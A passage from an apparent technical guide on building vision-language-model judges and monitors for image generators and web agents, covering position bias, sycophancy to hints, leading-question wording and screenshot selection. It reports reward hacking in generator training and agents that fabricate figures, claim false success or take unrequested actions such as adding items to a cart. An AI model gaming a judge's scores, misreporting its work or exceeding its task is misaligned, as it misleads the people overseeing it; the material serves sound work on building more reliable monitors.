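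Irrelevant details also affected the ratings. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture shifted every judge's ratings more than changing the brightness or colour of the whole image did.

### Choosing between images

Asking a judge to compare two images avoids the need for a stable scale, but the order of the images can decide the result. When Huang and colleagues swapped the images, Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its choices, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question without swapping. All five judges reversed more often after a swap than after a repeat. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the least stable ratings of the five but was the most stable in comparisons. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge that does badly in one format will do badly in another.

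Changing the labels on the images doesn't remove a judge's preference for a position. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen judge picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from a judge with no preference. When arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D, it picked the first image 51.8% of the time.

A judge that sees all the candidates at once can also change its choice when a worse one is added. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B three images for one prompt, and it chose the one that people also ranked first. When they added a fourth image, made for a different prompt and rated 1.1 out of 10 by the same judge, it switched to another of the original three. Across five open judges, adding various bad images changed the winner 22 to 31 percentage points more often than adding near-identical copies of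 one bad image, so noise alone doesn't explain the changes.

To correct for the effect of image order, Swap-Pair shows the judge only two images at a time and asks about each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge's real preference for image x over image y is q, measured in log-odds, and the image shown first gets a bonus of b. The log-odds for x are then q + b when x comes first and q − b when it comes second. The sum is 2q, so the bonus cancels as long as it is the same in both orders. Swap-Pair then removes any candidate that loses to a rival which also beats everything the candidate beats, and combines the sums for the remaining candidates into a ranking.

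The table compares four ways of asking Qwen3-VL-8B to pick the best image. For the last column, the model chose among nine images that people had rated. A random pick would score 0%, and always picking the highest-rated image would score 100%.

| Format | Calls for eight images | Top pick changes when the order changes | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
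| All images in one list | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Pairs, both orders (Swap-Pair) | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

Comparing pairs in a single order did no better than scoring items one at a time, and cost more than three times as much. Results improved only when the judge also saw each pair in the reverse order. Even then, it achieved well under half of the possible gain, or roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This two-order method, Swap-Pair, also needs the probabilities behind the judge's answers, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. A method that counts only the votes from both orders achieved 35.1% of the possible gain.

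VLM judges also tend to pick a winner where people see a tie. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares three judges with human annotators on which of two images expresses a value more strongly. The majority of annotators answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of judges did so for only five. In the 30 pairs where the human majority chose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one 22 times. The judges agreed with each other 74% of the time, far more often than they agreed with people, so a unanimous verdict from several models is weak evidence that people would see a difference.

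### Checklists, counts and positions

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' yes-or-no answers with those of five human annotators on 1,200 requirements, each paired with a generated image. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human majority on 86% and GPT-5.6 on 87%. One annotator agreed with the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time.

Gemini was a lenient judge. It wrongly accepted about 35% of the requirements that the images didn't meet and wrongly rejected about 10% of those that they did, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about +0.5. The paper describes it as moderately conservative because it wrongly rejected 95 requirements and wrongly accepted 73. But according to the annotators, the images met about 83% of the requirements, so Gemini had far more chances to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly. Answering "yes" every time would have matched the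 annotators on about 83% of the requirements.

These rates give a rough estimate for the cups. If a program accepts an image only when all three answers are "yes", and the judge's errors are unrelated, a correct image would pass about 74% of the time and an image with one fault about 29% of the time. The real figures should be better, because cups in plain view are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's average requirement, which also covers grammar and logic. Still, each added question gives the judge another chance to reject a good image.

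More than half of the disagreements with people involved several conditions at once, a spatial relation or an action. Another 13% involved problems reading text.

Gemini's verdicts were much more reliable for ranking image generators. Its ranking of ten generators had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.90, even though it agreed poorly with people on individual requirements (a kappa of 0.21). Many errors cancel out over the 120 requirements per generator. A model that ranks generators accurately may therefore be a poor choice for approving individual images.

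Models judge counts and positions much more accurately when they don't have to do it in one step. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used prompts at the limit of what generators can do, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. On 117 hard questions, a VLM's direct answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model instead marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and checked each mark, and ordinary code did the counting and measuring.

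For the cups, the model would draw a box around each cup and around the lamp. A program would then count the cup boxes and compare their horizontal positions with the lamp's. The model never has to confirm that there are three cups, which avoids the tendency to repeat a number from the prompt. The drawbacks are that GenOlympiad needs an average of 59.5 model calls per image and gives no score when the model can't place the marks, for instance because objects overlap.

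Asking the model once is enough for simple questions. On questions such as whether the tops of the dice are clearly visible, its answers matched people's 94.7% of the time.

### Web pages and charts

When judging web pages, models do worse on matters of degree, such as spacing, than on requirements that suit a checklist, such as a working menu. In *WebMMU* (2025), which had models build pages from mockups, the judge's scores correlated with people's at only 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. Part of the reason may be that a spacing error of a few pixels can be smaller than the area one visual token covers. People also disagree with each other about spacing.

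Explicit criteria help models judge web pages. *WebVR* (2026) tests judges on pages that models recreated from videos. The judges received both the code and a video of the result. Their agreement with interface experts rose from 64.0% to 86.7% when they also received a list of specific things to check. The same judges were tested with and without the list, so the list probably caused most of the improvement.

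Models can also agree closely with people about charts under similar conditions. *DV-World* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a detailed rubric for 210 tasks involving charts and dashboards. The model's weighted kappa with people, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82, compared with 0.90 between people.

Models agree less with people about what would improve an interface. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the majority human vote, with a false positive rate of 43%. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, and experts reached 0.72 with each other.

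A model can agree well with people overall and still miss details in images full of text. In *ImagenWorld*, Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score generated images, including screenshots and information graphics. It ranked pairs of images in the same order as people up to 79% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but it deducted too few points for unreadable text, glitches and misaligned layouts. To catch a garbled axis label, an operator could have the model transcribe the label, then use code to compare the transcription with the intended text.

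### Preference for a model's own work

A company may use the same model to build a web page and to judge it. The closest evidence on whether this is a problem comes from image captions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every judge tested favoured its own captions to some degree. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other's captions, so choosing a different model from the same family may not remove the bias.

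A judge may rate captions higher simply because their wording resembles its own. This bias could be smaller for rendered pages or pictures, where less of that wording is visible. Until someone measures it there, using a judge from another developer is a simple precaution.

### Training a generator on a judge's scores

A generator trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises those scores, as the robot arm did with the wrong drawer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in image generators. It first tested the judges on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect, such as a distorted object. A VLM-based judge called ORM, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, scored the clean image higher in 39 pairs, the defective image higher in 14, and both the same in the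 other 149.

Despite such ties, defects can spread if they accompany something that raises the score. For example, a generator might learn to draw a large, obvious racket because the judge rewards a recognisable one, and it could bend the frame without losing points. Hong and colleagues found distorted and duplicated objects after training with every reward they tried, including ORM.

The clearest measured damage came from HPS, a smaller scoring model trained on which images people prefer. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings of pictures from the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Higher ratings are better.

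| Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and a check for defects | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. The added check was a small Qwen model prompted only about unintended defects. It chose the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to the reward more than reversed the loss of realism.

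With ORM as the reward, GPT-4o's realism rating rose slightly, from 0.547 to 0.580, so the harm from training on a VLM judge was less clear by this measure. Adding the defect check raised the rating to 0.636. But GPT-4o is itself a VLM judge and may overlook some of the same defects.

A judge can also reward a fault directly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that began adding people nobody had asked for, because its reward model gave higher scores to images with people in them.

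The format of the judge's answers matters here too. Chang and colleagues trained the same generator with the same judge, changing only how they asked for its judgments. They used a separate preference model to compare each trained generator's images with those of the untrained generator. The generator trained on pairs judged in both orders won 10.2 percentage points more of these comparisons than the one trained on single scores, and 11.4 points more than the one trained on lists.

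## How to word the question

An operator who can't retrain a monitor can still reword the question they ask it. For fifty years, psychologists have studied how the wording of questions affects human witnesses. They are especially wary of leading questions, which suggest an answer or take an unproven fact for granted. The best-known experiments are in Loftus and Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974).

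In the first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of car accidents. After each film they wrote an account of the accident and then answered specific questions. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine read the same question, each with a different verb in place of "hit".

| Verb | smashed | collided | bumped | hit | contacted |
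|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (mph) | 40.8 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 34.0 | 31.8 |

The verb in the question changed the average speed estimate by up to 9 mph, while the cars' real speed had little effect. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one of the crashes at 40 mph.

In the second experiment, 150 students watched a film that included a four-second accident. Fifty then read the speed question with "smashed", fifty read it with "hit", and fifty got no speed question. A week later, all of them answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group with no speed question.

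Loftus and Palmer thought the verb had made the students remember a worse accident. But a student whose memory hadn't changed might have reasoned that a smash must have broken something. The experiment can't rule this out. The film contained no glass, so the experiment measured only false alarms.

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza tested the memory explanation. Their participants might see a hammer, later read about a screwdriver, and then choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the false information had damaged the memory of the hammer, misled participants should have done worse than the others, but they did about equally well. Many people who repeat a false detail may never have noticed the true one, or may have forgotten it.

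It is well established that false information can change what people report having seen. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, review half a century of research in which people reported, for example, a yield sign where they had seen a stop sign. The effect is stronger after a long delay and when the false information is repeated. People with exceptional memories of their own lives are as susceptible as others.

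Smaller changes in wording matter too. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment she ran with Guido Zanni in which 100 students watched a film of an accident. Half of them answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half answered the same questions with "the" in place of "a", which implies that there was one. Students who read "the" reported objects that weren't in the film about twice as often, and they answered "I don't know" less often.

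### Questions about objects that aren't there

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied Loftus's idea to ten VLMs in *PVFH-Bench*. For each of 258 photographs, they chose an object in the picture and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Some questions asked whether an object was there. Others assumed it was and asked for its position, for example "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" A model got credit on those only if it pointed out that the object was missing or otherwise avoided accepting that it was there.

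The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the published scores. Five of the ten models also have a reasoning mode.

| Question | Ten models, no reasoning | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the absent lookalike there? | 76.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | 71.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
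| Where is the absent lookalike? | 45.2% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning made the models worse at the last kind of question. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its reasoning, the model noted that there was no licence plate, looked for something the user might have mistaken for one, and settled on "right".

In most of these errors, the model deferred to the question's false assumption that the object was present. In more than two thirds of the cases where a reasoning model gave a position for an absent lookalike, the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. But the position questions also offered only two answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of the errors came from the false assumption and how many from the lack of a third option.

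The simplest fix is to ask first, in a separate call, whether the object is present, and to ask about its position only if the answer is yes. At the ten models' average error rates, this would cut invented positions for lookalikes from 55% to at most 24%. Wang and colleagues did not test this procedure, or any GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

### Suggested answers

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) asked five models 2,003 questions about 751 images, first neutrally, then with a hint that gave the correct answer, then with one that gave a wrong answer. For a picture of a dog, the hints were "I see a dog there" and "I see a wolf there". The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of the questions a model answered correctly when asked neutrally it got wrong after a wrong hint.

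| Model | Neutral | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | unclear | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | about 11% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | about 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | about 25% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | about 48% |

(For GPT-5, the paper's wrong-hint accuracies are identical to the neutral ones in every category. This is probably a copying error, since the paper also reports that wrong hints made 5% of all its answers wrong.)

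On picture puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a wrong one, so it was evidently repeating the hint. The gains from correct hints therefore don't show better perception. A monitor that repeats an agent's claims in the same way will look accurate as long as the claims are true, and will miss nearly all the false ones.

Larger models don't reliably avoid the problem. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, gave models multiple-choice questions in which every option was flawed, such as by giving an object the wrong colour. They then repeated each question and asked whether it contained a mistake. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, models chose a flawed option and kept denying any mistake in 93% of cases at 3 billion parameters, but only 16% at 72 billion. However, the share of cases in which they chose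 a flawed option while acknowledging a mistake rose from almost zero to 53%.

Liu and colleagues call this second pattern a weak sign of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. It might also be ordinary obedience, because the model had to pick something. The trend has exceptions, such as the Llama-based LLaVA-NeXT models, which denied the mistake in 94% of cases at 8 billion parameters and in nearly 100% at 110 billion. The newest models in the study are of GPT-4o's generation, so it offers little evidence about current ones.

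The same study tested whether adding "else" to the options helps. GPT-4o chose it 31% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 120 students. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the question contained a mistake worked better, and it answered yes in at least 77% of cases. But every question did contain a mistake, so we can't tell how often GPT-4o would answer yes when there is none.

### Forceful instructions

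Operators often add emphasis when a monitor gives vague answers. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested increasingly forceful prompts on three small open models, using 600 generated images in which the requested text or time was unreadable. The mildest of the five prompts was "Is the name clearly visible in this image?" The second politely asked the model to attempt a transcription, and the fifth demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

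Fabrication rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models, but each model's rate fell at some higher level of pressure. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong demands can trigger the models' safety training.

The first prompt asks whether there is a readable name, while the other four assume there is one. That difference probably explains the first jump better than tone does, because the first two prompts are both polite. An operator who softens a demanding prompt but keeps the assumption may therefore gain little.

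A follow-up study, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested nine open models on 800 images. The hallucination rate rose from 23% with the mildest prompt to 42% with the most forceful for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. The rate for InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14% throughout. The rate for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level, then fell almost to zero at the highest.

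These rates are rough because the paper's text and summary table give different averages for some models, and an automated check found that about a tenth of the images might not meet the design. In two of the eight categories, which asked whether an object was present, the strongest prompts also included an instruction to answer "PRESENT" when unsure, which changed the decision rule as well as the tone. A security team may want such a rule because it cares more about misses than false alarms, but it should choose the rule deliberately.

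### Questions that change the next answer

A monitor's prompt often contains several questions, and an earlier question, even a neutral one, can change the answer to a later one. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, using a table of numbered blocks. A figure called the director stands on the far side of the table and can't see the largest block because a partition hides it. The director says "move the largest block". A helper who considers the director's view would move the largest block that the director can see.

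When the prompt asked no other question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When it also asked which blocks the director could see, the rate rose by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models, even though they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little effect. The question about what the director could see raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate by 17 points but had no detected effect on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B.

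The first question seems to have changed how the models interpreted the request. Qwen3.8-27B took "the largest block" to mean the largest one in its own view in 39% of its reasoning records with the first question, compared with 12% without it. The effect persisted in the three GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested with the first question in an earlier turn of the same conversation.

It did help to add a sentence stating that the director neither knew about the hidden blocks nor referred to them. The six GPT models then chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies. They still chose the right block only 53% to 96% of the time, and most of their errors came from picking the visible block with the largest number painted on it.

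Another team found the opposite effect in an earlier version of the task. Asking what the director could see raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. An operator therefore can't predict whether a preliminary question will help, and should test the prompt with and without it. The effect may be smaller for monitors whose final question has only one sensible reading.

This is the only one of these wording studies to include GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of them, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies when asked the preliminary question first, but the researchers didn't test it without that question. None of the studies tested a Claude model, and the newest Gemini model tested was 2.5 Pro.

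### Borrowing from police procedure

Police forces have two procedures for this problem. One is to tell the witness that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup. The psychologists Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested this in 1981 by staging an act of vandalism in front of students. When the vandal was absent from the lineup, 78% of witnesses picked someone if their instructions implied that the vandal was there. Among witnesses told that the vandal might not be there, 33% picked someone.

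Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s for questioning witnesses. The interviewer asks for a full account without interrupting, tells the witness not to guess, and only then asks specific questions, based on what the witness has already mentioned. It usually produces more correct details and slightly more wrong ones. Some of its techniques, such as picturing the scene again, help people retrieve memories, so they have no obvious use for a model that still has the image.

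Leading questions can still influence a witness who has already described the event freely. Loftus and Palmer's students had all described the accident before they read the question about speed, and the verb in that question still changed their estimates. Questions that follow an open description therefore need neutral wording too.

| Step for a monitor | Where it comes from | Evidence from models |
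|---|---|---|
| Ask for an open description first | Cognitive interview | Indirect: listing a screen's elements first reduced errors in locating one |
| Ask whether an object is there before asking about it | "A" and "the" experiment | Strong support for asking directly; the two-step version is untested |
| Leave out the expected answer | Experiment with verbs | Strong, from Rahman and colleagues and the study of false counts |
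| Say that the event may or may not have occurred | Lineup instructions | None in these studies |
| Allow "cannot tell" | Lineup instructions | Mixed: models often ignore the option |
| Ask each question in a new conversation | Advice to test a witness's memory only once | Indirect, from Guo and colleagues |

### Rewriting a bad prompt

Suppose an agent has to book train tickets, and the operator gives a judge the final screenshot with this prompt:

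> The agent has booked two seats on the 9:15 train to Leeds. Look at the confirmation message and confirm that the booking went through. You must answer YES or NO without explanation.

The first sentence passes on the agent's claim as a fact, so the operator should replace it with what the user asked for:

> The user asked for two seats on the 9:15 train to Leeds. Look at the confirmation message and confirm that the booking went through. You must answer YES or NO without explanation.

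This version still assumes that there is a confirmation message, and "confirm" suggests the answer. The next version asks about both openly:

> The user asked for two seats on the 9:15 train to Leeds. Does the screenshot show a message saying that this booking is complete? You must answer YES or NO without explanation.

The judge may still repeat "two seats" and "9:15" from the prompt without reading them on the page. The operator can remove these details, have the judge copy them from the screenshot, and let ordinary code compare them with the order. The last change is to add the lineup instruction and a third answer:

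> Someone may or may not have completed a train booking on this website. Does the screenshot show a message saying that a booking is complete? Answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL. Answer CANNOT TELL if the screenshot is missing, blank or unreadable. If the answer is YES, copy the destination, departure time and number of seats from the page, and write NOT SHOWN for any that are missing.

Before asking the specific question, the operator can ask for a description of the screenshot, "if there is one", in a separate conversation. The description may mention something the specific question doesn't cover, such as a warning that the bank declined the card. Using separate conversations prevents the first request from changing the answer to the second.

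Some tasks lack details that code can compare. If the user asked for "a quiet hotel near the station", the judge needs the full request. It may need the log of the agent's actions too, since OSReward's judges were less accurate without the agent's text. The operator could remove the agent's claims of success, but this is untested.

### The cost of neutral wording

Neutral wording can make a monitor miss things that are there. Loftus and Zanni's students said "I don't know" more often when the question used "a" instead of "the", even about objects that had been in the film. The psychologist Steven Clark re-analyzed lineup research in 2005 and found that telling witnesses the culprit "may or may not be present" somewhat reduces correct identifications as well as false ones.

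When an object is rarely missing, asking first whether it is there can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 screenshots show a confirmation message and the other 10 show something similar. At the ten models' average rates in PVFH-Bench, asking first whether there is a message would prevent about three invented answers, but would lead the models to report about 28 real messages as missing. On a camera feed, the same mistake would mean missing a real fight. The extra question is worthwhile if an invented answer does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

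Removing hints can also lower a monitor's overall accuracy. By PENDULUM's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro is more accurate with hints as long as more than about 27% of them are correct. Most agents are probably right more often than that, so leaving the agent's claim in the prompt would probably raise overall accuracy. But the monitor's purpose is to catch false claims, and the hint makes it worse at judging those. The operator should therefore compare prompts with and without the claim separately on successful and failed runs.

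Neutral wording can still be specific. Naming the events to look for can help a monitor find them, as it did in the surveillance tests. For example, a user can ask "Is anyone in this clip fighting?" instead of "Describe the fight," which implies that a fight happened.

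## How to choose what the monitor is shown

The judge needs the screenshot that answers its question, however well the question is worded. A long run can produce more than a hundred screenshots, and the judge may overlook the important one if it gets them all, or never receive it if it gets only the last few. The operator also has to decide whether to include the agent's account of the run. Including it made OSReward's judges more accurate on average, but the account may contain the claim the judge is supposed to check.

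### All the screenshots or the last few

*WebVoyager* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks, came with a judge that developers still use. The judge gets the task, the agent's final answer and a chosen number of screenshots from the end of the run. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V as the judge agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw one screenshot, 81.3% when it saw three and 85.3% when it saw them all. The agent could take at most 15 steps, so even the full set was small.

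Showing the monitor every screenshot works less well on longer runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested judges on several agents, including OpenAI's Operator, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. As Operator's runs got longer, the WebVoyager judge, which sees every screenshot, and a judge that saw only the final one both agreed with people much less often.

When all three judges used OpenAI's o4-mini, the paper's own judge, WebJudge, agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge and 79.5% for the final-screenshot judge. WebJudge first lists the key requirements of the task. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it uses the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions to decide whether the run succeeded. Its input leaves out the agent's final answer because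 false statements in those answers had often led the WebVoyager judge to accept failed runs.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from selecting screenshots, because WebJudge also gets the list of actions, which the WebVoyager judge doesn't, and leaves out the final answer.

Some developers still rely on the end of the run. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the last 15 screenshots and the agent's answer. *Surfer 2* (2025) takes a majority vote over three GPT-4o calls, each given the last five screenshots. Voting can reduce random errors, but it can't recover evidence that none of the calls received.

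A WebJudge-style judge in *StructAgent* (2026) agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs. The paper reports the judge's false positive rate as 4.7%, which is 7 false acceptances out of all 150 runs. The usual definition counts only the failed runs in the denominator, which gives a higher rate.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, selects screenshots separately for each requirement of the task. In one example, an agent had to find and buy the best men's face wash.

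A model first writes the criteria from the task, without seeing the run. For the face wash, the agent must identify the product that GQ or Men's Health recommends, find it on Amazon and take the purchase as far as it has permission to go. In an early version, the model wrote the criteria and scored the run in the same call, so it could see the run and tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met.

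Models also add requirements that the user never made. In one task, the user wanted a music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. An older version of the verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but without the added criteria it would have passed with 5 out of 6. Some criteria are conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries if there are no organic ones, and the verifier drops them when the condition isn't met.

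Next, a model scores every screenshot against every criterion. In the face-wash run, screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while screenshot 13 scored 10 for the purchase. A judge limited to the last three screenshots would have missed the page that named the face wash. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and breaks ties in favor of later ones, because they show a more recent state of the page. A model then examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion.

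The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots added. If the text and screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence. A large difference between the scores suggests that the agent made something up. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%.

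A separate step checks for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the cart.

The verifier produces a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome result, which records whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that does everything right but hits a login wall can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. All figures below are for outcome.

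The procedure takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65. Most of the calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can do the relevance scoring.

### Results on 140 and 106 runs

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark they built from two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. In the table, "accepted" is the share of failed runs the judge accepted, and "rejected" is the share of successful runs it rejected. The d′ values are calculated from these two rates.

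| Judge and model | 140 runs: accepted | Rejected | d′ | 106 runs: accepted | Rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.8 | 60% | 12% | 0.9 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 1.4 | 28% | 18% | 1.5 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 1.2 | 40% | 12% | 1.4 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 1.3 | 26% | 29% | 1.2 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 2.8 | 8% | 31% | 1.9 |

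The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failed runs than the older judges, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. It is therefore better suited to filtering training examples than to uses where someone must review every rejection.

Giving the older judges a newer model closed only part of the gap with the Universal Verifier. The WebVoyager judge became clearly better at telling good runs from bad ones but was still well behind. WebJudge mostly just became stricter.

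Tests by Rosset and colleagues suggest that the verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although they conclude that it comes from the design alone. With GPT-4o, an older model, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failed runs in the set of 140 and had a d′ of about 1.5. The older WebVoyager design did about as well with a newer model.

Which part of the design helps most is less clear. Rosset and colleagues credit the screenshot scoring in one place, but elsewhere estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the gain in kappa. They did not test this by removing the steps one at a time. Writing the criteria first takes only one or two model calls, so an operator on a small budget could reasonably start with that step.

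The 1% figure is probably too favourable, because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the same 140 runs, over 32 rounds of changes. About 59 of those runs failed, so 1% is less than one run. The 8% figure comes from tasks they had not tuned the verifier on, but the labels for those tasks have a different problem.

### Annotators who changed their verdicts

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, first after seeing the task, the criteria and the run, and again after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 of their verdicts on outcome, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

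Many of these changes were probably corrections. One annotator first accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then found that none of them appeared in the screenshots. In another run, where the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, the annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, and overlooked a cheaper car in the list. So people also fill gaps with what is usually true, and an explanation that points to a particular screenshot can help them notice when they have done so.

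But 33 of the 34 changes moved towards the verifier's verdict. Rosset and colleagues did not plant any wrong verdicts, so the study can't show how often the annotators would have followed a mistaken one.

The results for the 106 runs in the table use the second-round labels. Against the first-round labels, the Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs, and its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. So the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and reaches its 88% agreement rate, only on labels that people gave after reading its reasoning.

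The later labels may also disadvantage the other judges, because the annotators reconsidered the runs with help from only one judge. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs in its developers' tests but only 64% here, although both sets use tasks from the same benchmark. The different agent and stricter labels may each explain some of that drop.

### Turning the screenshots into text

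*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts every screenshot into text before judging. Its benchmark of 220 English and Korean web tasks tests whether an agent's answer is supported by what the agent saw. In one run, the user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but that statement never appeared on the screen. The agent's search had found only loosely related pages, such as one on "Diabetes Burnout".

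The judge first records the visible text in each screenshot, along with important icons, photos and colours. At this stage it must not decide whether the run succeeded or compare the screen with the agent's answer. It then splits the answer into separate claims and links each one to recorded evidence that might support it. Finally, it checks whether the evidence does support the claim.

Nam and colleagues compared this with giving the same judge model the screenshots directly. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people, who sorted each run into one of four categories by whether it succeeded and how well the evidence supported the answer.

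| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with earlier extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between the Universal Verifier and the older judges, because the model and the runs stayed the same. But it doesn't prove that text is better than images, because the extraction step processes each screenshot separately, whereas the other methods shrink the images or show several at once. The benefit may come mainly from processing one screenshot at a time, which the Universal Verifier also does.

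If the extraction step leaves something out, the later steps can't recover it, because they don't receive the image. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both features, but the extracted text didn't mention them, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried misjudged the run. The judges agreed with people 83% to 86% of the time on tasks that depended on visual details, compared with 90% to 95% on tasks that mainly required finding the right label or menu.

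Extraction can also add things that aren't there. The prompt tells the model to write the most plausible reading when a common Korean product name looks slightly garbled, and to note its uncertainty. That is sensible for a blurred letter, but it could lead the model to replace what is shown with a more familiar name. A later step that ignored the note would treat the guess as evidence.

An operator can reduce both risks by linking each line of text to its screenshot. The judge can use the text to find the relevant moment in a long run, then check the screenshot before ruling on a detail such as a colour or a price.

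### Blind lineups and sequential unmasking

Police forces and crime laboratories face a similar choice, because information that helps an investigation can also bias the person examining the evidence.

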